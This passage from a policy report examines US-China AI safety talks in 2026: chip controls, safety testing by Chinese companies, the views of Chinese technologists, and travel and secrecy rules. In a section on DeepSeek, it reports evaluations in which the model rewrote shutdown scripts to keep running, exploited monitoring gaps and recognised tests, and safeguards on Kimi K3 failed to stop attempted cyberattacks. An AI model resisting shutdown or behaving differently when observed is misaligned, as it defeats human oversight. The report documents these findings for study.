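The disagreement about global rules is more serious than the one about the name. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, rejected any "globalist scheme of control". Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said on 28 September that China wanted the UN at the centre of AI governance (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026). He praised the bilateral dialogue in the same answer. China can therefore present the dialogue to developing countries as support for the UN, and American officials can deny this to their own voters.

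### Shenzhen, November 2026

On 10 November Bessent said at a dinner in New York that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to the *Straits Times*. Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador, also spoke at the dinner. In Phoenix Television's account, Xie asked for wider cooperation in trade, science and culture, and only Bessent brought up AI.

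Six days later, on the Monday of the summit week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. The new measures also cover chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Xi still met Trump that Thursday and asked for more coordination against AI risks. The passage on AI in Xinhua's account contains no complaint about chips. On trade, Xi asked the two sides to address each other's concerns, which could include the chip controls.

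Trump said afterwards that the leaders had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. Bessent was more specific, though not entirely consistent. In an interview carried by AsiaOne, he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and later that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The first rule would cover a drone that picks its own target in a small skirmish, while the second might not. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. Without Chinese confirmation, this understanding is much weaker than the Lima one.

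It is unclear whether the dialogue session due in November took place. Bessent travelled to Shenzhen, and He Lifeng attended the leaders' meeting there. But neither Xinhua's account nor the report of Bessent's interview mentions a session, and five days later Gilad Abiri's essay in Caixin still treated it as upcoming. The two men may have discussed AI without announcing it, or the governments may count the leaders' conversation as the session. If a separate session took place, He Lifeng is the most likely person to have led the Chinese side.

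The leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan for what they call constructive strategic stability. The plan would be an obvious place for AI commitments, but Xinhua does not describe its contents.

### What Chinese participants want done about chips

Some Chinese participants want to discuss the chip controls first, or at least alongside safety. The delegation in Geneva took this approach. Geopolitechs, whose author has taken part in unofficial talks, attributes a similar view to unnamed Chinese policy analysts. These analysts find it hard to trust American safety proposals while Washington treats AI as a zero-sum contest and restricts China's access to computing power. Some add that a country worried about frontier AI should first regulate its own labs. American participants reply that California has an AI safety law and that existing federal rules on consumer protection and cybersecurity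 already apply to AI.

The *China Daily* editorial that accused Washington of contradicting itself over export limits is close to this position. But it supported the dialogue, so it criticized the controls and did not make dialogue conditional on changes to them.

Xiao Qian, Zhao Minghao and Qi Haotian would hold talks on narrow subjects whatever happens to the chip controls. Their proposals, such as incident notices and crisis exercises, can work without a change in chip sales. Cai Cuihong, who looks for topics that avoid advanced chips, takes a similar position in practice. Soon after the May summit, her centre at Fudan University published a paper on the meeting. *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credited the summit with a more pragmatic approach to AI even as technological competition intensified.

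A third view is that safety talks are useful because China can trade them for relief from the controls. Americans attribute this view to Beijing more readily than Chinese writers express it. Chris McGuire, who worked on the controls under Biden, thinks China sees Washington's interest in talks as a chance to win concessions that would help it close the AI gap with the United States, according to Domino Theory.

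The evidence that Beijing links safety talks to chip controls is circumstantial. Xi reportedly asked for looser controls in September, the same week the two governments agreed on the dialogue. He Lifeng handles both trade and AI, so he could easily offer progress on one in exchange for progress on the other. If Chinese commentators are right that Washington asked for talks out of fear, Beijing would naturally want something in return, but that is an inference. The commentators themselves concluded that China should build its own chips.

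Past easing of chip controls gives the leverage view little support. The Trump administration approved limited sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China in January 2026, when no AI dialogue existed. Bessent says that few Chinese orders followed because China wants to build its own chip industry. Gewirtz says that Chinese regulators stopped laboratories from buying Nvidia chips because they feared giving Washington leverage. Beijing would therefore probably not offer much in return for more H200s. It might offer more for better chips, or for the equipment to make its own.

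### Trading chips for safety

Safety talks are difficult to keep apart from chip controls. Suppose Washington licensed the sale of 100,000 advanced chips, and in return Beijing promised that Chinese laboratories would test every new model for dangerous hacking abilities and hold back any that failed.

China could count the chips as they arrived, but the Americans would need access to model weights, training data or code to check the tests properly. Some Chinese experts regard such inspection as a red line because it could serve as a cover for spying. Without that access, the Americans would have to rely on Chinese reports. They could also never get the chips back, and Chinese laboratories could use them to train the models that worried Washington.

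China would face risks too. A new president or Congress could stop the licences after China had changed its rules. Some Chinese analysts also fear that a later administration would use China's disclosures as evidence that it was breaking the agreement.

American analysts give several other reasons for refusing such a trade. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan 2026) gives as its main reason that safety is a hard problem that keeps changing, so people who work on it only as a favour to another country will do it badly. This argument is persuasive for research but less so for simple obligations, such as reporting an incident within a day, which governments can fulfil without enthusiasm.

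Singer thinks Washington should reject "chips for safety" in 2026 as it did in 2024. He considers a grand bargain to relax the whole AI competition unrealistic and undesirable.

Others want to keep the controls because they think safety depends on the American lead. In a May 2026 policy memo, Anthropic argued that if Chinese models caught up, companies in both countries would rush their products out and both governments would hesitate to regulate. That month, Bessent said he doubted the two countries would be having the same discussions if China were ahead. McGuire wants to combine narrow safety talks with tighter controls, so that the United States can write the AI rules it prefers and then press China to adopt them.

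McGuire's proposal also links chips to safety, but in the opposite direction from the Chinese request for relief from chip controls. Chinese critics say Washington wants to hold China back and then impose American rules on it, and McGuire more or less agrees. An American who wants to keep the two subjects apart would have to reject both his plan and the Chinese request.

A minority of American analysts would consider loosening the chip controls in return for a safety pact. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations would accept such a deal. He calls the controls "an act of aggression" and points out that they did not stop China from building powerful AI. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA Group makes the more limited argument that technical talks become harder when Americans publicly describe Chinese progress as the product of theft and loopholes.

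A trade might work better if each side gave something it could take back. Washington could, for instance, let Chinese companies rent computing power abroad for six months at a time, since rented access can be cut off, unlike chips that have already been exported. Beijing could do something visible in return, such as publishing test results for China's most capable models. Either government could stop if the other did. But the November restrictions limit this kind of rental, and Chinese officials who already discourage purchases from Nvidia may not want to depend on foreign data centres.

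### Safety in parallel

Sheehan proposes "AI safety in parallel", which requires no bargain between the two countries. Each makes its own AI safer, whatever the other does, because a disaster would harm it. Officials and experts from both countries meet to improve each other's work and to learn what the other side is doing. Binding agreements would be welcome, but the talks do not depend on them.

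An exchange might begin with American officials explaining how they test whether a model tries to escape its operators' control. Chinese officials could then use the method at home without promising anything. The Americans could also tell from their questions whether the Chinese officials had thought seriously about the problem. Sheehan distinguishes this from trust. The Americans would gain confidence in the Chinese officials' understanding, which is easier to judge in a meeting than their intentions.

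For four years, China has made companies register and test their models. Sheehan opposes copying its censorship but thinks American officials could also learn from its registration and testing procedures.

The main danger is that people can also use a test for a harmful ability to learn how to build that ability. Sheehan's rule of thumb is to share techniques that improve safety much more than capability. By that rule, a technique that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable would be worth giving even to an adversary. Singer would withhold the prompts that testers use to extract sensitive data, as well as specialised knowledge in fields such as biology.

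Exchanges would help most where Chinese testing is weak. In May, Sheehan said Chinese companies' tests for frontier risks were far behind those of American laboratories, partly because compulsory government tests already took up so much of their effort. Singer points to the Shanghai AI Laboratory as an exception, because Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said its results resembled his company's.

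Xiao could accept most of this proposal, since she too wants technical exchanges and does not expect trust. Those who want the controls discussed first would like it less, because it offers China nothing on chips and Sheehan says the Americans should walk away if chips are all that Chinese officials want to discuss. But it also requires no concession from China, so Chinese officials could take part without accepting the controls.

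The arrangement of September 2026 only partly follows this design. Bessent's stated agenda of testing methods and incident alerts is close to what Sheehan and Singer recommend, but Bessent and He Lifeng discussed it in the trade talks, which are meant for bargaining. To keep safety apart from chips, the governments could give the dialogue to technical agencies and leave the controls to the trade negotiators. However, He Lifeng is a vice-premier, so he can get several ministries to cooperate more easily than a Foreign Ministry department can.

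Sheehan admits that his approach may be too modest. Each government could still skip a safety measure that slowed it down. Better information about the other side might make a government less tempted to do so, or more tempted if it learned that its rival was doing very little on safety.

### Common ground on paper

*Promising Topics for US-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, a 2025 study by Saad Siddiqui, Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues, looked for areas where the two countries already agree on the risks of AI and how to govern them. It compared more than 40 policy and corporate documents from both countries in their original languages, sorting the contents with an adapted version of AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies.

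Chinese and American documents overlap moderately or strongly on several subjects, including concern about opaque algorithms and unreliable systems, support for involving many kinds of organisations in governance, and the expectation that AI itself will help improve safety. These are useful subjects for a first meeting because neither side would have to persuade the other that they matter.

The 2024 Geneva talks achieved little because the Chinese wanted to discuss export controls and the Americans did not. Comparing the two governments' safety policies would not reveal this, even though both had plenty of documents about AI risk. Documents also cannot show which of two goals an official would sacrifice for the other, or whether a company follows its own policy when a competitor is about to release a better model.

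Similar words may also describe different practices. An American company that promises transparency may mean publishing test results, while a Chinese company may mean filing information about its algorithm with the CAC. The two could discuss transparency for some time before noticing the difference. The study also predates Mythos, so it cannot show how far that model changed either government's priorities.

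### What the next meetings could show

Critics of the talks can cite the timing of American restrictions. The Commerce Department acted three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen. Five days after the meeting, Caixin reported that Washington had also blacklisted Megaspeed and other Southeast Asian companies, one of them connected to Alibaba. There is less evidence for the further claim that the talks themselves hold China back, because neither government has announced any Chinese promise to slow down or accept inspections. The critics' case would be weaker if the United States used the new channel to warn China about an accident at an American laboratory, because Washington would be giving China useful information and admitting a failure.

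Supporters of narrow talks can say that Beijing has kept attending despite the chip controls, and that the understanding in Lima and the planned channel both came without a deal on chips. But these are small results for two and a half years. If the channel still had no contact points and no definition of an incident a year after the leaders agreed to it, critics could fairly call it symbolic. A Chinese decision to suspend the dialogue over new chip rules would hurt the supporters' case more, since it would show that the two subjects cannot be kept apart.

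The leverage view would gain support if Washington relaxed a control soon after China accepted a safety measure. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs will probably take up much of their time. A joint announcement on chips and AI testing would suggest that one was exchanged for the other, even if both governments denied it. If testing progressed while the controls stayed in place, that would suggest China has its own reasons to take part.

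In a Caixin essay, Abiri proposes that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system, because incident notices help only after something has gone wrong. Meeting such requirements would delay releases. Chinese officials would have to consider whether they could accept the delay while chip controls limited their computing power, and American officials would have to consider whether it would end their lead.

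## Whether companies, technologists and the public share the concern

Incident notices and shared tests would depend heavily on Chinese companies, which train the models and would be the first to see one misbehave. Many have signed safety pledges, but fewer publish test results. Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that studies AI safety and tests models, found that only five of China's ten leading developers had reported safety evaluation results with any release over the past year. Thorbecke cites the figure from Concordia's annual report, *State of AI Safety in China*, published in July 2026.

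### What companies promise, test and publish

Zhipu signed the voluntary Seoul commitments of May 2024, in which companies promised to say what level of risk would make them stop developing or releasing a model. The domestic pledge of December 2024, also voluntary, had many more Chinese signatories. China Media Project lists Baidu, the security firm Qihoo 360 and a subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, among them.

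A second count of published tests is much less favourable than Concordia's. SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found model-specific safety results for 31 of them (3.6%), and only nine of those results were available by launch day, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026).

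The two figures are compatible because Concordia counts companies and SemiAnalysis counts models. If a company released 60 models and published results for one, Concordia would count the company as having published, while SemiAnalysis would count 59 models without results. Many of the 857 models are probably too old or small to be expected to undergo much testing for frontier risks. Companies may also test models without publishing the results. Neither figure has an American equivalent, so they show that disclosure is rare in China but not how it compares with disclosure elsewhere.

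DeepSeek has become more open about safety testing. Earlier press reports said it had tested models for frontier risks and kept the results to itself. In 2026 it paid Concordia AI to test V4 Pro 0813, and DeepSeek had no right to review or veto the findings. Concordia's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) came out on 26 November and covers cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control.

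In all five areas, the model's dangerous abilities were below those of the best open and closed models. It could help a user find and exploit software flaws, but it couldn't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. The shutdown results were more worrying. The model rewrote shutdown scripts to keep itself running in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them.

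Because DeepSeek publishes its weights, anyone can download the model and run it in the less safe form. Deliberate attempts to bypass the safeguards also cut its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. A month earlier, AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) had reported that a Chinese AI safety group found DeepSeek's latest model safer than earlier versions, but still able to exploit gaps in monitoring.

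Concordia AI warns that the model often recognised the shutdown tests as tests, so it could behave differently in real use. American models do this too. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored nearly 80% for recognising tests, the highest of any model in an evaluation by the firm Neo Research. The firm's co-founder, Clement Neo, still thinks Western laboratories have done more to address the problem, while Chinese ones have concentrated on capability scores.

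DeepSeek's decision to commission this report is the best evidence so far that a leading Chinese company wants outsiders to look for frontier risks. But if the number in the model's name is a date, the report appeared more than three months after the model was ready, too late to affect its release.

Chinese safety research is also growing, though mostly at universities. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports that Concordia counted 57 papers on frontier safety in April 2026, up from about 36 the previous June. The Shanghai AI Laboratory can evaluate very capable models, but *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) found little public evidence that the lab can make Alibaba, Tencent or DeepSeek hand over a model before release.

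### Why a forbidden answer worries a company more

A Chinese company has good reason to worry more about its chatbot giving a forbidden answer now than about its models becoming dangerous in a year. Any user can ask a chatbot a political question and post a screenshot of the answer within minutes. The CAC knows which answers it wants to prevent, and it decides whether the service can launch publicly. When Baidu launched its chatbot Ernie, a Chinese developer suspected that the service might soon be suspended because it was so difficult to moderate content well enough to satisfy the authorities, according to ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI*.

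A model's dangerous ability may never cause harm, or it may hurt a foreign company months later through a downloaded copy that nobody can trace. Chinese law doesn't yet name any ability that would keep a model off the market. If a company with ten safety engineers moved five of them from political questions to tests for self-copying, it would be accepting a risk its managers understand very well to reduce one that no regulator has asked about.

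Tests of Moonshot's models fit this explanation. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that Kimi K2 Thinking censored its answers heavily in Chinese but relatively little in English, Spanish or Arabic. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute later found that the safeguards on the more capable Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. In a simulated company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of an attack's 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The tests covered different models, but they suggest that Moonshot's safeguards were strongest in the areas the CAC would check.

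Alvin Wang Graylin, who visited the Shanghai AI conference in July 2026, heard much the same from people in the industry. In his part of the collection by Graylin and colleagues, he writes that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as compliance, already find the rules burdensome, and give little priority to loss of control. Several people told him that American chip controls make matters worse, because a laboratory short of computing power is more likely to test less thoroughly. That is plausible, but extra chips wouldn't by themselves give a company a reason to use them for safety tests.

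Paul Triolo, who attended the same conference, was more hopeful. He thinks Chinese institutions now treat safety partly as an engineering problem and that the argument over whether China needs bodies for frontier safety is largely settled. He and Graylin can both be right, because Triolo's examples are mostly laboratories and institutes that evaluate models or study governance, while Graylin was describing companies that sell models.

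### What Moonshot removed from Kimi

Moonshot has since gone beyond content rules. On 24 October 2026 it announced that it had removed cyber-related material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data and from the simulated tasks on which the model practised, while keeping its general coding skills. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the model scored 81.0% on the company's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the changes.

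The filtered model therefore fell twice as far short of a perfect score, by 19 points rather than 9.5. Moonshot made a real sacrifice by giving up some ability in a model it wanted to be its best. The filtering made the model less dangerous but not harmless, since it was still better at hacking than its predecessor.

Moonshot said it did not want to publish open weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This standard is relative to what others have released, so if American companies released a better hacking model, Moonshot could then release an equally good one and keep its word. A fixed limit would be stricter, but a company that adopted one alone would fall behind competitors that did not.

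The timing suggests that Moonshot may have wanted to protect its right to publish open models, whether or not it also wanted to prevent harm. A week earlier, the Chinese government had proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting tools that use AI to find software flaws. Moonshot could hardly have retrained a model of that size in a week, but the press had reported since July that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to advanced models, so the company had time to prepare.

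Other companies have taken smaller steps. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in September and October that Z.ai had released its GLM-5.3 model in stages and that ByteDance had set up a new safety department. In May the newsletter reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while protection against loss of control stagnated. Companies probably find misuse easier to take seriously because it involves a recognisable criminal and a victim who might complain.

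The government's testers may reinforce this. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, has a central role in safety tests and corporate commitments, according to AI Safety in China. CAICT also ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes its latest programme, which covers coding models, AI smartphones and automated tests of agents. Companies that prepare for those tests will learn a good deal about insecure products, but perhaps less about models that resist their operators.

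### Leaders who want general AI

Chinese companies' safety habits matter more because several of them aim to build more than modest tools. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors at a closed meeting in May 2026 that he was devoted to building artificial general intelligence, according to a leaked transcript that Thompson cites. Moonshot lists general AI and global expansion as its goals. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told Thompson that executives at other Chinese laboratories have talked on earnings calls about unleashing AI that improves itself.

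Chinese researchers are publishing more papers on what they call "L5" AI, which could govern its own improvement without human intervention. Xue Lan of Tsinghua wants to avoid a nearly identical stage.

General AI may mean something less dramatic in China, however. Graylin and colleagues describe laboratories that define it as a system "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab finds that Chinese scientists tend to expect it to emerge slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world. Robots have to wait for physical events, such as a machine finishing its cycle, so this route might give engineers more warning than a sudden improvement in software. The L5 papers suggest that some researchers are also interested in a faster route.

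Chorzempa observes that Chinese laboratories expect to use American safety work, which helps explain how they can be so ambitious yet do little safety research of their own. If an American company solves a hard problem first and publishes the answer, a follower saves time and money. Waiting for the answer is sensible as long as it arrives before the follower builds a dangerous system. A laboratory six months behind would have at most six months to learn and adapt the method, and American companies may keep some methods secret. A method that relies on monitoring every user would also be of little use for a model anyone can download.

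### Liu Shengyu's post

Liu Shengyu (刘胜与) works at DeepSeek on kernels, the low-level programs that make calculations run quickly on AI chips. On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei called for a slowdown, he published a personal essay that spread widely online. Irene Zhang (2026) translates parts of it in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*.

Liu expects AI to write kernels as well as he does within six to twelve months. He mourns the loss of a skill he spent years perfecting and thinks he may have to become a "mecha pilot" who directs AI agents. He writes that he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too," because if he stopped working, other companies would still develop their models and end his career in the same way.

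He sees two possible futures. In one, which he calls communism, AI makes everyone much better off. In the other, which he names after the video game *Cyberpunk 2077*, a few technology companies control most resources and a tiny minority has the best AI. He thinks open, cheap models can help prevent the second, but he does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide them. He compares Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies.

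Liu is afraid of AI, but he fears losing his work and living under a private monopoly more than he fears machines that nobody can stop. His argument that restraint by one person or company changes nothing in the race would also support an agreement between governments, though he doesn't draw that conclusion. His own remedy, free weights, would make an agreement harder to enforce because no government can recall a published model. It also wouldn't put everyone on equal terms, because the largest open models need expensive computers, which the same few companies are most likely to own.

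The Chinese technology sites Huxiu and 36Kr and the state-owned outlet Yicai covered the post sympathetically. DeepSeek neither endorsed it nor asked Liu to remove it, and it was still on WeChat five days later. On Zhihu and Xiaohongshu, two platforms popular with technology workers, comments were overwhelmingly supportive. People praised DeepSeek's inclusive vision, dismissed Amodei's warnings as alarmism and called Anthropic "techno-fascist".

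### Are technologists hardening?

Zhang sees this reaction as part of a larger change. Chinese technologists grew up in an international field and believed until recently that they shared ambitions and business sense with their American colleagues. She argues that they are now discovering that some Americans really see themselves as fighting a new Cold War. The Chinese group with the most contact with American AI researchers, she says, is starting to think that only anti-Chinese ideology motivates them.

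She describes a conversation in Seoul that summer with a Chinese man who had worked around AI for years. She told him that Amodei prefers democracy, expects AI to bring enormous power, and therefore wants democracies to stay ahead. The man found the idea almost too simple to believe. He was more surprised than angry, but his reaction supports her view that Chinese readers often look for a hidden plan when an American is stating a sincere belief.

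The online comments can't show how common the hardening is. People who liked Liu's post were more likely to reply, moderators may have removed some comments, and anyone can post, including people who have never trained a model. There is also no similar set of comments from 2023 to measure a change against. The online comments do show that people can express such anger openly and find an audience for it.

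A case outside the comment sections gives Zhang's claim some support. asiabits' *Chinese AI star leaves Anthropic over China rhetoric* reports that the physicist and AI researcher Yao Shunyu left Anthropic after less than a year. He said a key reason was its description of China as an "adversarial nation" and its ban on subsidiaries of Chinese companies. But he then joined Google DeepMind's Gemini team, so he was rejecting Anthropic's politics rather than American-owned laboratories in general.

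Chinese engineers also have more practical complaints. In June 2026 Anthropic accused Alibaba of using 25,000 fake accounts to hold more than 28 million exchanges with Claude, according to TMTPost's *异教徒Anthropic，与全世界结仇* ("Anthropic the heretic makes enemies of the whole world"). Soon afterwards, Alibaba banned its own staff from using Claude. Losing a favourite tool, or seeing their employer accused of theft, can anger engineers who have never studied American ideology.

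Eleven days later the same site published TMTPost's *Anthropic的中国门徒* ("Anthropic's Chinese disciples"), about how the company had shown Chinese developers a path to success other than OpenAI's. Chinese companies evidently dislike Anthropic but also study its business. Technologists could likewise reject Amodei's politics and still use his company's safety research, although they might find it harder to say so in public.

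### What surveys of the public can show

The Chinese public seems much more positive about AI than the American public. In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 83% of Chinese respondents agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of American respondents.

Ipsos surveys people online and cautions that its Chinese respondents are more urban, educated or affluent than the general population. Some respondents may also hesitate to criticise a technology that the state promotes. The survey predates Claude Mythos and the escaped agents of 2026, which may have changed some people's views.

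More importantly, the question was about products and services. A person can like a translation app and still think that a far more capable system could escape control. The answers also don't show whether people want their government to discuss AI with Washington, or what they would give up for an agreement. To find out, a pollster would have to describe a specific danger and a specific sacrifice, such as a year's delay in new models.

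The New York Times attributes the remoteness of doomsday warnings for many people in China to a cultural tendency to see AI as part of nature rather than as a destructive force, and to confidence that the state could shut it down. Culture can't be the whole explanation, since Zeng Yi and Andrew Yao come from the same culture and fear a catastrophe.

Chinese people worry about AI that affects their own lives. Liu fears for his work, and Hu Xijin's acquaintances fear that AI agents might steal their passwords. These fears are related to frontier risks. An agent that stole a password would be doing something its owner did not want, and a government could use that example to explain loss of control to the public.

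### The comparison with climate change

In *How China became climate-pilled*, Kyle Chan (2026) argues that Chinese policymakers will take large-scale AI risks more seriously once they see them as a domestic priority rather than a foreign demand. He thinks this happened with climate change.

In the 1980s and 1990s, China's peak electricity demand often exceeded supply by 10% to 20%, and rolling blackouts were common. China helped found the UN's climate science panel in 1988 but resisted binding limits on its emissions, arguing that rich countries had caused most of the problem. Some Chinese commentators called the climate issue a "low-carbon conspiracy" (低碳阴谋), a Western plan to slow China's development, which is very similar to the charge that AI safety is a way to contain China.

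Twelve Chinese government agencies spent four years studying how climate change would affect China. Their 2006 report found that it already threatened the country's ecosystems and food supply. In 2011 China made clean technology a core part of its five-year plan, and talk of a conspiracy stopped, possibly with help from the censors. Chan concludes that Chinese leaders now sincerely believe in the danger. He argues that if they cared only about energy security, they would not be trying so hard to move away from coal, which China has plenty of.

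*An Accidental Climate Revolution* (Ding and Seligsohn 2026) gives a less flattering account, in which China is transforming the world through mundane means without taking up climate leadership. The disagreement matters for AI because, if Chan is right, good evidence of danger could change policy by changing leaders' minds. If ordinary economic interests were the main cause of China's climate action, evidence alone would achieve much less, and someone in China would also have to profit from AI safety.

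Chan's own dates suggest that evidence changes policy slowly. In 2007, a year after the national assessment gave leaders a Chinese study of the harm to China, they were still resisting foreign demands. President Hu Jintao said that rich countries should cut emissions first and that economic development was the top priority for developing ones. Nine years passed between the start of that study and the 2011 plan, and an AI model would be long out of date after nine years.

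The comparison works best for how Beijing responds to harm at home. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* explains that China has banned companies from offering virtual partners or family members to minors. Regulators dropped some requirements that industry would have found hard to meet but strengthened the protection of children. They did not need a treaty or an American example to do this, and they still encourage AI companions in principle.

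The comparison with climate policy works less well for incentives. Cutting emissions created industries because Chinese companies could sell solar panels, batteries and electric cars. Security companies can sell protection against AI hackers, but hardly anyone earns money by delaying a model that might escape human control. Clean technology also reduced China's dependence on imported oil and gas, whereas a limit on training would leave the country further from the self-reliance its leaders want in AI.

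The evidence is also different. Chinese scientists could measure droughts and harvests in their own provinces, while the best-known AI escapes have happened at American companies, which makes it easy to treat loss of control as an American failure. Cyberattacks are the AI danger most likely to become a Chinese priority first. Chen Yixin already worries about what Claude Mythos and similar models could do to critical infrastructure. Government engineers could test such an attack on copies of Chinese power, banking and hospital systems in months rather than years. They would also learn something about loss of control by letting an agent built on a Chinese model loose in the same copies.

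## How much room Chinese participants have

A Chinese engineer who saw an AI agent misbehave in a test might need government approval to travel to meet an American colleague and discuss it, and even a video call could raise questions about secrecy. Scholars of diplomacy seem to travel more easily, but they also know which subjects to avoid. Americans have to judge how much the Chinese state has shaped what either group tells them.

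### Three readings

Some people think Chinese experts hold a real debate about AI safety within limits that everyone understands. Others think the state manages what these experts tell foreigners, so that China seems responsible while little changes at home. A third view is that the experts' public writing matters less than the private advice they give officials.

| Reading | The same author in Chinese and English | After a summit | In policy |
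|---|---|---|---|
| Debate within limits | Nearly the same | Authors keep their disagreements | Rules sometimes change after public argument |
| Managed messaging | More about safety and cooperation in English | Authors adopt the new line together | Little changes at home |
| Private advice | The boldest ideas appear in neither | Authors may publish what they had already told officials | Ideas turn up in official texts without any public debate |

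Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, could believe what she writes about catastrophic risk while also choosing her words for a foreign audience and giving her old colleagues franker advice.

### Permission to travel

In February 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (Timsina, 2025) gives two reasons: travellers might reveal confidential information about China's progress, or the Americans might detain an executive as a bargaining chip. The second fear had some basis, since Canada had arrested Huawei's chief financial officer at Washington's request in 2018. GZERO Media (2025) reports that the advice came as warnings from officials in technology hubs such as Beijing and Shanghai, and that there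 was no official ban.

The advice later became a requirement for some people. ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent at firms like Alibaba* (2026), a Bloomberg report from May, says that certain founders, researchers and executives at private companies now need approval before any trip abroad. China has long restricted travel by prominent university researchers, nuclear scientists and managers of state companies, but extending this to private firms was unusual. Officials choose whom to restrict partly by how important they think each person is to the country. Bloomberg's anonymous sources could not say how many people the restrictions cover.

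In late September the Taiwanese news site Newtalk relayed a second Bloomberg report that the spouses and children of some AI and semiconductor executives also need approval to travel, even for short trips. The requirement is not a general travel ban, and it is unclear whether it applies to every restricted person's family.

A State Council regulation on leaving and entering China took effect on 15 September 2026. Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) gives the text in Chinese and English. Article 4 lets the Commerce Ministry and other departments stop citizens from leaving China if those citizens have broken technology export rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. Exit bans for the other offences in that article last from six months to three years, but this clause sets no limit on a ban's length. Officials must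 normally explain a ban in writing, but Article 6 lets them give no explanation if doing so could affect national security.

The regulation is narrower than some headlines suggested. Two lawyers at the firm Han Kun explain in *841 号令深度解读* (宋 and 管, 2026) that it does not create a general requirement for approval to leave the country. But its wording leaves officials a good deal of discretion. The political scientist Chong Ja Ian says in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that outsiders will learn only from actual cases how China uses this "wide remit".

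An engineer who wants to discuss safety with Americans can't wait for those cases. If the government adopts its proposed export ban on AI that generates malware, explaining to an American how a Chinese laboratory tests models for hacking ability might count as an export. A cautious employer would probably not approve a trip to discuss such tests.

These rules are meant to protect technology and don't punish opinions about AI risk. They probably affect people who train models more than people who write about policy. CISS scholars have met Americans in Bali, Dubai and Munich in the past three years. An American at such a meeting may hear a good account of Chinese views on risk but learn much less about what happened in a particular Chinese test.

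### Secrets and forbidden subjects

Secrecy law adds to the uncertainty. Since July 2023 the Counter-Espionage Law has covered documents and data that concern "national security and interests", even if they are not state secrets. The State Secrets Law, as amended in 2024, has rules for "work secrets" (工作秘密), information that is not a state secret but would do some harm if it leaked. Researchers could have trouble telling whether either law covers a failed safety test at a leading laboratory. Chen Yixin lists leaks among the main dangers of AI, so they would be unwise to expect much leniency.

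Censorship affects AI policy less than many other subjects. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, Sheehan (2023) found that public debate about AI rules was unusually lively and open, although Chinese experts faced taboos and would not propose anything that contradicted Xi's stated wishes. He suggested the debate was open because the subject was technical and new, and ministries and state companies had not yet spent decades defending their interests in it. By contrast, hardly any debate was possible about Taiwan.

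Sheehan's reasons are weaker now than in 2023. Xi and Trump now deal with AI themselves, the Ministry of State Security has its own view of it, and several ministries want to lead on it. But in the summer of 2026, the Party's theory publications printed nearly opposite opinions about runaway AI within two months of each other, which would be hard to explain if officials had settled on one message.

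### Barriers on the American side

American rules also keep the two groups apart. In 2020 Trump barred Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering the United States if they had ties to institutions that support China's policy of sharing technology between civilian and military users, and Biden kept the ban. Academics who work with a rival country may also have to check whether their partners are on sanctions lists or have military links, and whether export controls cover the technology (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, 2025).

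The Entity List makes engagement harder for safety researchers because it includes the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The listing restricts exports and does not forbid conversation, but a university lawyer may not want to decide when a conversation about software counts as an export.

Chinese and American researchers still write papers together. Bucknall and colleagues found that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the most common country for American AI safety researchers' foreign co-authors, though most American work in the field has no foreign co-author. Academic contact has therefore continued despite the rules so far, but publishing a paper together requires less trust than discussing an unpublished failure.

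### How advice reaches officials

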